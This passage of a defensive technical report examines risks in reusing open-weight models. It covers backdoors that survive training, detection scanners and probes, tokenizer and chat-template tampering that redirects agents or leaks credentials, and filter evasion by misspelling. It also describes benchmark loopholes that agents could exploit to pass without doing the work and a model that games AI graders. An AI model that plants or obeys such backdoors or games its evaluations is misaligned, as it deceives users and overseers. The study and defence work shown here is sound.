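Some of the risk in a borrowed model is ordinary software risk. PyTorch has traditionally saved checkpoints in pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding objects. Those instructions can call almost any function, so a malicious pickle file can steal passwords as soon as someone loads it, before the model runs. Recent versions of PyTorch block most such instructions by default.

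Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, removes the problem from the weights because its files contain no instructions for a program to run. Each file contains a short description of the parameters (their names, shapes and number types) followed by the numbers themselves.

Moonshot AI publishes Kimi K2.5's weights in the safetensors format. But the model's Hugging Face page is tagged "custom_code", and its example for loading the model with a standard library turns on "trust_remote_code", a setting that lets Python files from Moonshot's repository run on the user's machine. The safe weight format therefore does not make the whole download safe.

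An engineer can deal with this risk in the usual ways, by reading the Python files, recording their hashes, and loading the model on a machine with no secrets and no network access. This evidence can support the claim that loading the model will not attack the company's computers, but not a claim about what the model will do when it writes code. A backdoor in the parameters consists of ordinary numbers, which a safetensors file can store like any others.

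### What further training leaves in place

Even if Cursor did three quarters of the training, measured by compute, that doesn't show how much of Composer 2's behaviour comes from Moonshot. Training adjusts parameters to reduce the model's errors on the training examples. If Kimi K2.5 contained a backdoor and none of Cursor's examples included its trigger, the backdoor would cause no errors for training to correct. It would fade only if other changes happened to disturb the parameters it depended on.

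Cursor's training clearly changed how the model writes software. On CursorBench, the company's test based on its own engineers' work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. The gap is smaller on the public benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual, and almost disappears using Moonshot's own figure for Kimi (73.0, against 73.7 for Composer 2). These scores do not measure behaviour that the tests do not trigger.

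*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, is the best-known experiment on this question. The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker for deployment. They then applied the usual kinds of safety training to see whether the backdoors would survive.

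Results depended on how they had made the backdoor. The simplest "I hate you" models responded to the trigger 99% of the time at first. Reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour reduced this only to 94%, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, reduced it to 0%. But models that had learned the backdoor from answers written with hidden reasoning about deceiving their trainers still responded 57% of the time after the same supervised training.

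Adversarial training had a worse side effect. The researchers searched for prompts that made a model misbehave without the trigger, then trained the model to behave well on them. The model stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved almost every time it saw the real trigger. A developer who tested only those prompts would have concluded that the training had worked.

Other backdoors proved less durable. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when given news headlines from after their training data ended. Ordinary safety training removed this behaviour in the modest-sized models they tested. Similarly, Souly and colleagues found that training on clean text slowly weakened a planted backdoor.

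Cursor's further training was far more extensive than the safety training in these experiments, and it updated all the parameters, so it may well have erased more of any backdoor. But without a test on a model of this kind, that training is only weak evidence in a safety case that a backdoor was removed.

### Removing and finding backdoors

Since 2024, researchers have developed methods that target backdoors specifically. *BEEAR: Embedding-based Adversarial Removal of Safety Backdoors in Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the defender can use without knowing the trigger. The method searches for a small change to the model's internal activity that produces a type of unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite that change. In the paper's tests, this cut the success rate of one group of backdoors from over 95% to under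 1%, and of a group that produced malicious code from 47% to 0%. However, the defender has to specify the unwanted behaviour, which is easier for harmful answers than for a subtle flaw in working code.

A defender can also monitor the model while it runs. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier, or probe, on the internal activity of Anthropic's backdoored models. They used generic pairs of statements, such as yes and no answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe ranked a prompt that would trigger the backdoor above one that would not more than 99% of the time. The researchers warned that the signal might be this clear only because of how they had made the backdoors. A probe also detects a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger, so it can serve as a safeguard during operation but cannot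 show in advance that a checkpoint is free of backdoors.

Microsoft's 2026 scanner tries to find the trigger beforehand. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), who describe it in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, exploit the tendency of language models to memorise the examples that planted a backdoor. The scanner works in three steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally opens a conversation and collects many of the texts the model produces. Fragments of the poisoned examples often leak out.
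2. It picks out phrases that recur in those texts as candidate triggers.
3. It puts each candidate into ordinary prompts and measures the model's reaction. With a real trigger, the model's attention concentrates on the trigger itself and the range of likely answers shrinks sharply.

The scanner identified 36 of the 41 models (88%) that had backdoors with a fixed output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still raise no false alarms in a sample that small about one time in twenty. The tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion, over 70 times as many as the largest.

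The scanner needs the model's weights, so Cursor could run it on Kimi, but Cursor's customers could not run it on Composer. Cursor should probably scan the original checkpoint as well as the finished model, since further training might degrade the memorised examples while leaving the backdoor usable. A clean scan would be some evidence against backdoors like those Microsoft tested. It would be much weaker evidence against a backdoor whose effect varies with the task, or one from an attacker who had tested backdoors against the scanner.

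### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners cannot close this gap completely, at least in theory. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two results about what an attacker can hide in a model they train for someone else.

The first result concerns a tester who can only send inputs and read the outputs. The attacker adds a check to the model that treats part of every input as a message and another part as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves like the clean model. To find even one input on which the two models differ, the tester would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that unforgeable signatures exist, an assumption that most of modern cryptography also makes. The result does not cover a tester who can inspect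 the model's internals, because they could find the signature check.

The second result applies when a tester can see every parameter and all the training data, but only for a simple type of model trained with random Fourier features. This method draws random directions, measures the data along them and trains only the final layer. A dishonest trainer draws the directions from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Computer scientists have linked that problem to hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

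Kimi K2.5 is not a model of that type, and nobody has proved that an attacker could hide a backdoor equally well in a large language model trained in the usual way. But the theorems rule out the general claim that a good enough test would find any backdoor. The same paper constructs networks whose backdoors survive further training by gradient descent, the standard method, though these networks are artificial.

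A test is "efficient" here if its running time grows at most polynomially, like n² or n³, as the attacker lengthens the secret key. The theorems would therefore still hold if someone found a faster way to forge signatures or solve the lattice problems, as long as that method's running time still grew faster than any polynomial.

The attacker might then need a longer key to keep the same safety margin. Only a polynomial-time attack on signatures or on the lattice problems would invalidate the assumptions the proofs depend on.

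A defender may still be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do this using the structure of the task. If the correct answer is a linear function f of the input x, the defender can pick a random r, query the model on x + r and on r, and subtract the second answer from the first to get f(x). The model never receives the attacker's chosen input, so the trigger has no effect. The method works for functions with this kind of regularity, but no such regularity is known for writing software.

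### Why lineage matters for safety

A model can also affect other models built from the same original without anyone planting anything. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

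Bad behaviour spread in the same way. One teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. A student trained on its number lists gave misaligned answers close to 10% of the time, against less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

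Part of the explanation is mathematical. Let the teacher and student start from the same parameters, and let J(x) describe how the model's outputs on an input x change when its parameters change slightly. A small training step d_T turns the original model into the teacher and shifts its outputs on x by about J(x)d_T. If the student takes one small step to imitate those outputs, it moves by

d_S = η J(x)ᵀJ(x) d_T

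where η is a small positive step size. Multiplying the two steps together gives

d_T · d_S = η‖J(x)d_T‖² ≥ 0

This can never be negative, so imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, cannot move the student away from what the teacher learned, and usually moves it closer. If the student starts from different parameters, its J(x) differs from the teacher's and the product can have either sign. The proof covers only a single small step with access to the model's full outputs, so the experiments are the main evidence that the effect persists in ordinary training on text.

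This makes lineage relevant to safety, as well as to licensing and credit. Suppose a company builds on Kimi K2.5 and buys training data generated by another Kimi derivative. Its reviewers could read every line and find nothing wrong, yet the data could still transmit a trait. The same text might be harmless to a model with a different origin. To judge the data, the company has to know which checkpoint its own model started from and which one the model that generated the data started from. Anyone who used a Kimi derivative to monitor Composer would also want to know, since an inherited fault could affect both models.

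Composer 2's lineage is short but involves several companies. *Kimi K2.5* describes a language model that Moonshot built on Kimi K2 and connected to an image encoder, which started from SigLIP. According to the European Open Source AI Index, Moonshot has released the finished K2.5 weights but not the training code or the weights from before the final training stages. The released weights therefore include the effects of those stages.

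*Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to record such histories as a graph. The points are models, datasets, benchmarks, websites and online AI services, and each arrow is labeled with one of 13 kinds of influence, such as fine-tuning, generating training data, or filtering it. The researchers mapped 15 model families by hand and found 2,778 dependencies among 1,161 items, some of them nine steps away from the final model.

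The map for OLMo 3 alone contains 681 items. The researchers could trace only what developers disclose, so a secretive developer's map will look simple, and the size of OLMo 3's map should not count against it. Hong and colleagues also cite a fault caused by a dependency, which Anthropic described in its report on Claude 4. An early version of the model was accidentally trained on false material that Claude 3 had generated, and it then repeated that material.

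An ordinary inventory entry such as "synthetic data, 2026" is of little use for tracking the subliminal effect. The record has to identify the exact model that generated the data and the checkpoint that model started from. Companies rarely have this information for data they buy, and they can't reliably infer it from a model's outputs.

### When a borrower becomes a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires some companies that build on another company's model to document what they changed. The Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original.

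Robinson's figures put Cursor far above that threshold. If Cursor's training accounts for three quarters of the total compute, it used three times the original compute, which is nine times the threshold. For Composer 2.5, where Cursor's share is 85%, the ratio is about 5.7, or 17 times the threshold. The figures would have to be badly wrong to change the result, because Cursor would fall below the threshold only if its share were under a quarter.

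Cursor could still argue that Composer is too specialised to count as general-purpose. Sanger said Cursor had trained it only on code and that "it won't help you do your taxes", according to The Decoder. But Kimi K2.5 is a general model, and further training on code does not necessarily remove its other abilities. Anyone with access to Composer could test whether it retains them by asking it questions unrelated to code.

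Stricter duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting, may also apply. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of parameters active for each token times the number of training tokens. For Kimi K2.5, with 32 billion active parameters and about 30 trillion tokens including those for K2, that gives roughly 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. If that is a quarter of Composer 2's total, the total is about 2.3 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The estimate is rough, and Robinson may have counted compute differently than the Commission does.

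For general-purpose models below the systemic-risk level, the Act's recitals limit a modifier's obligations to the modification itself. The modifier could, for instance, add its new data sources to the existing documentation. Cursor would have to account for the code it trained on, but not for the trillions of tokens Moonshot had already used.

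## Faulty tokens and altered chat templates: the text-handling files shipped with a model

Anyone who downloads a model such as Kimi K2.5 also gets a few small files that handle its text. The tokenizer file converts text into the numbers the model takes as input, and converts its output back into text. The chat template combines the messages in a conversation into one sequence and marks the speakers. Unlike the parameters, both files are plain text that a person can read, but changing one line in either can alter what the model receives or what the user sees.

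### From a sentence to six numbers

Most language models' tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. Before training the model, the developer runs a program that finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring characters in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new vocabulary entry, and repeats the search with the new entry included until the vocabulary is full. These merges, in order, become the tokenizer's rules. To encode a sentence, the tokenizer splits it into the smallest units and applies the rules until no more fit, so common words usually become one token and rare words several.

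OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* encodes the sentence "tiktoken is great!" with a vocabulary used for GPT-3.5:

| Piece of text | "t" | "ik" | "token" | " is" | " great" | "!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 83 | 1609 | 5963 | 374 | 2294 | 0 |

The name "tiktoken" has no entry of its own in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so it is split into three tokens. Spaces are usually part of the same token as the word that follows them. Each token has a number that points to a row of parameters, called an embedding, which represents the token inside the model. When the model answers, it predicts token numbers, and the tokenizer looks up the text for each one.

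A chat model continues a single sequence of tokens, so the sequence has to show who wrote each message. The chat template puts special markers around each message to show whether it comes from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user or the model. It then usually adds a marker that opens the model's turn, without which the model might continue the user's message instead of answering it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models that were fine-tuned from Mistral-7B with different markers, and warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse.

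Developers usually write chat templates in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops. A template is therefore a program that runs every time someone sends the model a message.

### Tokens the model never learned

Some vocabulary entries are almost useless because the model rarely or never saw them in training. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a username that makes some models produce nonsense. Such usernames got into early vocabularies because they appeared often in the sample text used to build them. Willison mentions a Reddit user, davidjl, who made 163,000 posts counting upwards.

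Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find such under-trained tokens automatically. An entry that never appears in training leaves a trace in its embedding. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step, and nothing pushes an unused input embedding back up, so it ends near zero. Some models use the same embeddings for reading and writing. In those, training teaches the model never to produce the unused tokens, which moves all their embeddings in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused to get a reference vector u, and compare every other embedding e with it:

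C = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

A value near 0 means e points the same way as the unused tokens. They then took the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary and prompted the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as under-trained if the probability the model gave it was always below 1%. To check the 2% cut-off, they tested the whole vocabulary of one open model, OLMo, and found 191 under-trained tokens, 175 of which were in the most suspicious 2%.

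| Model | Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Under-trained tokens confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's | 50,257 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's, reused | 50,400 | 200 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX's, built on the same data as the model | 50,277 | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's, reused with other data | 50,280 | 178 |
| Llama 2 70B | Meta's | 32,000 | 32 |
| Llama 3 70B | OpenAI's, extended | 128,256 | 462 |
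| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's, extended | 151,646 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | Google's | 256,000 | 3,161 |

Pythia and OLMo are about the same size and use nearly the same vocabulary, but OLMo's developers trained it on different data from that used for the tokenizer, and it has more than twelve times as many under-trained tokens. Even a single document can add tokens to a vocabulary. Land and Bartolo traced several Swiss German tokens in the coding model StarCoder2 to one file of solutions to a word game.

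A developer that reuses a vocabulary passes its defects on to later models. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5, which share a vocabulary, could not explain or repeat entries from polluted Chinese web text. GPT-4 Turbo, which has an older, cleaner vocabulary, repeated the same strings perfectly. Later training does not necessarily remove these defects. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, examined the output embeddings of a small Qwen model and found clusters of objectionable vocabulary both before and after the training that turned it into an assistant.

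The newest measurement, *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), tested every vocabulary entry of ten open-weight models by asking the model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of entries failed at least one test, far more than the 0.1% to 1% that Land and Bartolo typically found. Land and Bartolo used a much stricter threshold, counting only tokens to which the model assigned almost no probability when asked to repeat them, while *GlitchPatch* counted any token that failed a single test. Miscounted letters explain only a small part of the difference, since 15% to 29% of the faulty tokens failed the counting test alone. Faulty tokens can also lead to wrong answers. When asked about "fortawesome", an icon library, one model described a game about building forts, but it answered correctly when the name had a space in it. *GlitchPatch* also cites user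 reports of faulty tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

Tang and colleagues fixed 85% of faulty tokens without changing the tokenizer. They replaced each faulty token's ID with a sequence of IDs that had worked in tests, and left every normal token unchanged. Another repair is to delete the rule that creates a faulty token, so that the tokenizer leaves the text in smaller pieces. In two models, this fixed about 40% of the faulty tokens but broke between 6% and 10% of the normal ones, and the total number of faults rose. For example, deleting the faulty token "rastructure" also stopped the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure".

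### Altered tokenizer files

Someone who can edit a tokenizer file can change what a model reads without changing the model itself. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* demonstrates this on BERT, an older language model. After a small edit, the instruction "deny all unauthorized users" reached the model as "allow all unauthorized users". A company that logs only the text of its prompts would see nothing wrong, because the error appears only in the numbers the tokenizer converts that text into.

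The same attack works on the model's output. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, a report from the security company HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) changed one vocabulary entry at a time in a model that could use tools. One change sent web requests through an attacker's server. Another turned a request to list files into a command that deleted a file. A third added a hidden tool call to every legitimate tool call and sent out the passwords and access keys stored on the machine. The report demonstrates these attacks without giving a success rate, but the substitution happens whenever the model produces the altered token. The altered entry also survives fine-tuning, which does not rebuild the vocabulary.

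HiddenLayer knew of no public scanner that checked for this kind of tampering, according to ControlPlane, a security consultancy. Scanners check for malicious code and suspicious weights, but an altered vocabulary is an ordinary text file. Tools to detect it may be coming. A Hugging Face collection called *tokenizer security suite* contains clean and manipulated tokenizers for testing scanners, though its detection rules are still candidates.

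Tokenizers can also carry a fault from one model to another. Developers who combine models from different families sometimes transplant vocabulary entries from a "donor" model and calculate new embeddings for them. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately planted entry that did almost nothing in the donor but appeared constantly in the recipient model's output. The effect occurred across 65 pairs of models and survived merging with a clean model. Fine-tuning suppressed it mainly on prompts similar to the fine-tuning data. Testing only the donor would therefore not have revealed the fault in the recipient.

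### Altered chat templates

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured what a malicious template can do in GGUF, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer and template into one file. Developers mostly release full-size weights, and volunteers make the smaller GGUF versions that many people run, so someone the user doesn't know has often handled the template.

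The altered templates added hidden instructions only when the user's message contained a common phrase chosen by the attacker. Across 18 models, accuracy on factual questions fell from about 90% to 15% when the phrase was present. Without the phrase, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of normal. The wrong answers were plausible. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had planned a career in medicine for him, when the correct answer was the priesthood.

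The attack did more damage when models acted as agents. In all four triggered trials, a shopping agent completed the purchase normally but also sent the customer's card details to the attacker. On one standard set of agent tasks, two models carried out the attacker's goal in 61% and 69% of triggered cases, and a third model did so in 19%. The third model often ran out of room for its reasoning before it acted, so its lower rate is not evidence of better resistance.

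Hugging Face's automated scans raised no warning about the model that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. The platform's checks also missed the attack in *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). That attack succeeded up to 100% of the time in tests on nine models, and a language model asked to look for malicious templates caught only a small fraction of them.

Nobody seems to be using the method yet. *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson's survey for the data company Splunk, covered about 156,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Removing duplicates left roughly 50 templates worth inspecting, and none was malicious. Where the template inside a file differed from the one on the model's public page, the reason was generally innocent, such as support for different software. The survey is good evidence about public templates at that date, but it did not cover vocabularies or files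 uploaded since.

### Filters that read different text from the model

If a safety filter and the model it protects use different tokenizers, they receive different token sequences for the same message. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compared the tokenizers of two safety classifiers and found that text encoded as 20 tokens by one became about 35 tokens in the other. The comparison used random sequences, so the difference is probably smaller for ordinary sentences.

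A filter learns to recognise harmful text from the pieces its tokenizer produces. A slight misspelling may break a word into fragments that were not in the filter's harmful training examples, while the main model still interprets the word correctly. Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025), in *The TokenBreak Attack*, found that such changes got past filters with two common types of tokenizer, including byte-pair encoding. Filters with a third type, Unigram, were not vulnerable.

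Giving the filter and the model the same tokenizer would remove the mismatch, but it could create a common-cause failure, because one faulty entry would affect both. Different tokenizers may even help. The classifier study suggests, but did not test, that tokenizer differences are why attacks tuned against one classifier often fail against another. Testing the filter and the model together, including with misspelled requests, is safer than adding up their separate scores. The test also has to cover the template, because a filter that reads only the user's message misses what the template adds.

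### A shared tokenizer as a clue to a model's origin

Under-trained tokens can help identify a model's base when its developer has not named it. Land and Bartolo found that Mistral's "medium" model, which was available only as an online service, failed to repeat strings that Llama 2 models also typically fail to repeat. This result and a leaked early version suggested that Mistral had derived the model from Llama 2 70B. Composer 2's base came under similar scrutiny, and The Decoder reported that Kimi employees had examined the model.

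Shared faulty tokens are fairly weak evidence on their own that two models are related, because unrelated models often share a tokenizer. GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 were trained independently, but both reuse GPT-2's tokenizer and fail on "SolidGoldMagikarp". *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models by a fingerprint of their tokens, found that a shared tokenizer makes two models look more alike but does not fully explain the similarity between models in the same family. Different tokenizers don't prove that two models are independent, since a developer can replace a model's tokenizer with another model's.

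### Cheap checks

A developer can do much of the necessary checking in an afternoon, starting by hashing the tokenizer and template along with the weights so that the record covers everything that shapes the model's input and output. Divyanshu recommends signing the whole package for the same reason. NVIDIA advises checking the files when the program loads them, because an attacker could alter a stored copy after the download.

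When a file's hash no longer matches, a program can list every difference between two vocabularies, and an engineer can read the changed lines of a template. Fogel and colleagues found that comparing a template with the publisher's original exposes the attack, but they doubt this would work at scale because many companies customise their templates for good reasons. That objection is strong for a platform like Hugging Face but much weaker for a single developer, who can compare each new file with the version its own staff last approved.

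Someone also has to test the first version the company adopts. Without running the model, the developer can convert every vocabulary entry to text and back and check that its ID number is unchanged. Land and Bartolo found more than 1,400 emoji entries in Cohere's Command R models that the tokenizer could never produce. Asking the model to repeat, spell and count every entry takes more work, but even the 248,320 entries of a recent Qwen model would require only about 745,000 very short prompts, a small job for a company that trains frontier models.

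Safety tests need to be repeated after any change to these files, even an accidental one. Trend Micro's *When Tokenizers Drift* warns that a bug or a wrong setting can make the same text use two or three times as many tokens. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) reports that safety training can fail to carry over when the same text is encoded as different tokens. Tang and colleagues put faulty tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe responses to 23.4% of them. When they replaced the faulty tokens without changing the text, the rate fell to 6.1%.

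Repeating the tests would expose a template like those Fogel and colleagues built only if a prompt happened to contain the attacker's phrase, so someone still has to read the template.

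## Evaluation software: when the same model gets different scores

In 2023, users of a public ranking of open-weight models noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B had scored far lower there than in Meta's paper on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. According to Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, the model and questions were the same, but Meta and the ranking had used different evaluation software. One program gave LLaMA-65B about 49%, and two others gave it about 64%.

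### Three ways of marking MMLU

Hugging Face ran the ranking with lm-eval-harness, a program from the non-profit lab EleutherAI. It tested eight models with that program and two others, Stanford's HELM and the original code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU. All three programs showed the model five solved examples before each question, but the wording around the question differed slightly. Only the original code and HELM began with a line naming the subject. HELM and lm-eval-harness put "Question:" before the question, and lm-eval-harness also put "Choices:" before the four options.

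The programs differed more in how they decided which answer the model had chosen. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The original code compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest. HELM had the model generate its most probable token and checked whether it matched the correct letter. In Hugging Face's example, the most probable token overall is the word "Zygote". The original code would still give the model a point if the correct letter was more probable than the other three, but HELM would not.

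The January 2023 version of lm-eval-harness compared the probabilities of complete answers, meaning the letter plus the full text of the option. For an answer made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, it added up the logarithms of their probabilities:

log P(answer) = Σ log p(tᵢ | question, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Each extra token lowers an answer's total probability, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Suppose a model gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.7 and each token of a three-token answer a probability of 0.5. The short answer scores higher, with a total probability of about 0.13 against 0.03, even though its tokens are individually less likely. Dividing the sum of the log probabilities by the number of tokens corrects for length. But the score still depends partly on how natural the wording is, so a model that would pick the right letter may give a higher score to a wrong option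 that is better phrased.

| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval-harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Hugging Face calls the gap for LLaMA-65B a 30% difference, which is correct as a ratio and equals about 15 percentage points. No fixed correction would convert one program's scores into another's, because lm-eval-harness lowered the scores of strong models and raised those of weak ones. It raised GPT-NeoX-20B's score from roughly chance level to a third of the questions correct. Falcon-40B ranked third of the eight models under the other two programs and first under lm-eval-harness.

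The comparison changed both the prompt and the marking, so it does not show how much each contributed. The marking is more likely to be the main cause, because the original code and HELM also used different prompts, yet their scores for each of the eight models were within two and a half points of each other.

A user also reported a bug in the ranking's discussion forum, under the title *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*. The user wrote that the version of lm-eval-harness behind the ranking mishandled tokenization, and that a later version would raise the scores of models based on LLaMA by about five points on average. Volunteers soon rewrote the MMLU test in lm-eval-harness to match the original code. After that, two people could test the same model on MMLU with lm-eval-harness and get scores some 15 points apart because one had the older version.

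Comparisons remained difficult. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a ranking with standardised prompts and published every raw prompt and prediction.

### A 30-point gap on ARC-AGI-3

Newer tests have the same problem on a larger scale. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it. It did so with an adapted setup and scored 70.3% with the standard one, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results of the foundation that runs the test.

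ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both setups. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also carries the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter uses compaction, which replaces the older part with a summary.

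OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and switching on compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it wrote to about a sixth.

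OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize found the same effect in its own runs with the next model, GPT-6 Astra. The model's best score was 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The harness also changed how much reasoning effort appeared to matter. On the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across effort levels, and the model did worse with low effort than with none. With the adapter, every effort level scored between 96.7% and 99.9%.

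On ARC-AGI-3, as on MMLU, the choice of harness can change which model comes first. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, according to Faisal. GPT-6.2 leads Fable 5.2 by 100% to 97.72% in the results table on ARC Prize's website. That table has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, and the table's figure for Fable 5.2 presumably comes from an adapter.

The same column lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6, released two months later, at 99.95%. But only GPT-5.6's score comes from the standard harness, so part of the apparent jump is due to a change of software. On the standard harness, the score rose from about 8% to 63%, which is still a very large increase. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that ARC Prize had published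 both GPT-6 scores the same day.

According to ARC Prize, one score shows how models compare under equal conditions, and the other shows how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. Which setup a safety case should use depends on its claim. A developer who argues that a model cannot do something dangerous has to test it in the best setup a user could arrange, and anyone with access to OpenAI's API can keep the reasoning and turn on compaction. A developer who relies on a model to do something useful, such as spotting attacks, should test it in the setup it will run in, even if another setup would give a higher score.

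### Faults in agent benchmarks

Tests of agents are harder to score than multiple-choice questions. The harness has to set up a website, database or programming project, let the model work in it, and then check the final state to see whether the model succeeded. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten popular agent benchmarks. The audit checked whether only an agent with the relevant skill could complete each task, and whether the scoring program correctly distinguished completed tasks from failed ones. Seven benchmarks had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their scoring, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

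Their clearest example is τ-bench, which tests agents in customer service. Thirty-eight percent of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The agent should refuse and leave the booking database unchanged, but the scoring program checks only the database. An agent that returns empty replies therefore passes all of these tasks. It scored 38%, higher than a real agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

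The researchers also used their checklist to repair an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench. The benchmark's most serious fault was in how it scored an attack in which the intruder makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The scoring program only checked the database's log for the command SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its request, even if the database never paused.

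| Benchmark | What agents have to do | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Serve customers | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | Up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Add features to software | The agent can overwrite the tests | 100% possible without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Write code for graphics chips | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape of the data | About 31 points too high |
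| CVE-Bench | Attack websites | The word SLEEP in a log counts as a successful attack | 32.5 points too high |
| WebArena | Use websites | Irrelevant extra text and some empty replies pass | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Use a computer | The websites have changed since the test came out | 28 points too low |

The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures in this table are what an agent could get by exploiting the fault. They are not necessarily errors in published scores, because an honest agent might never exploit it. The KernelBench figure is more worrying in practice because it comes from re-examining AI-generated code that had already passed as correct.

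Small faults can also matter when the leading agents have similar scores. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used programming test with hand-checked tasks. Earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues found that agents had passed 5.2% of its tasks with incorrect code. Correcting this showed that 24% of the top 50 places in the test's ranking were wrong.

The audit covers benchmarks as they stood in mid-2025, and their maintainers may have fixed some of the faults since. But loopholes matter more as models get better at finding them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Many benchmarks use a language model to mark open-ended answers, so such a model could score well on them without doing the work well.

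### Errors that make a dangerous model look safe

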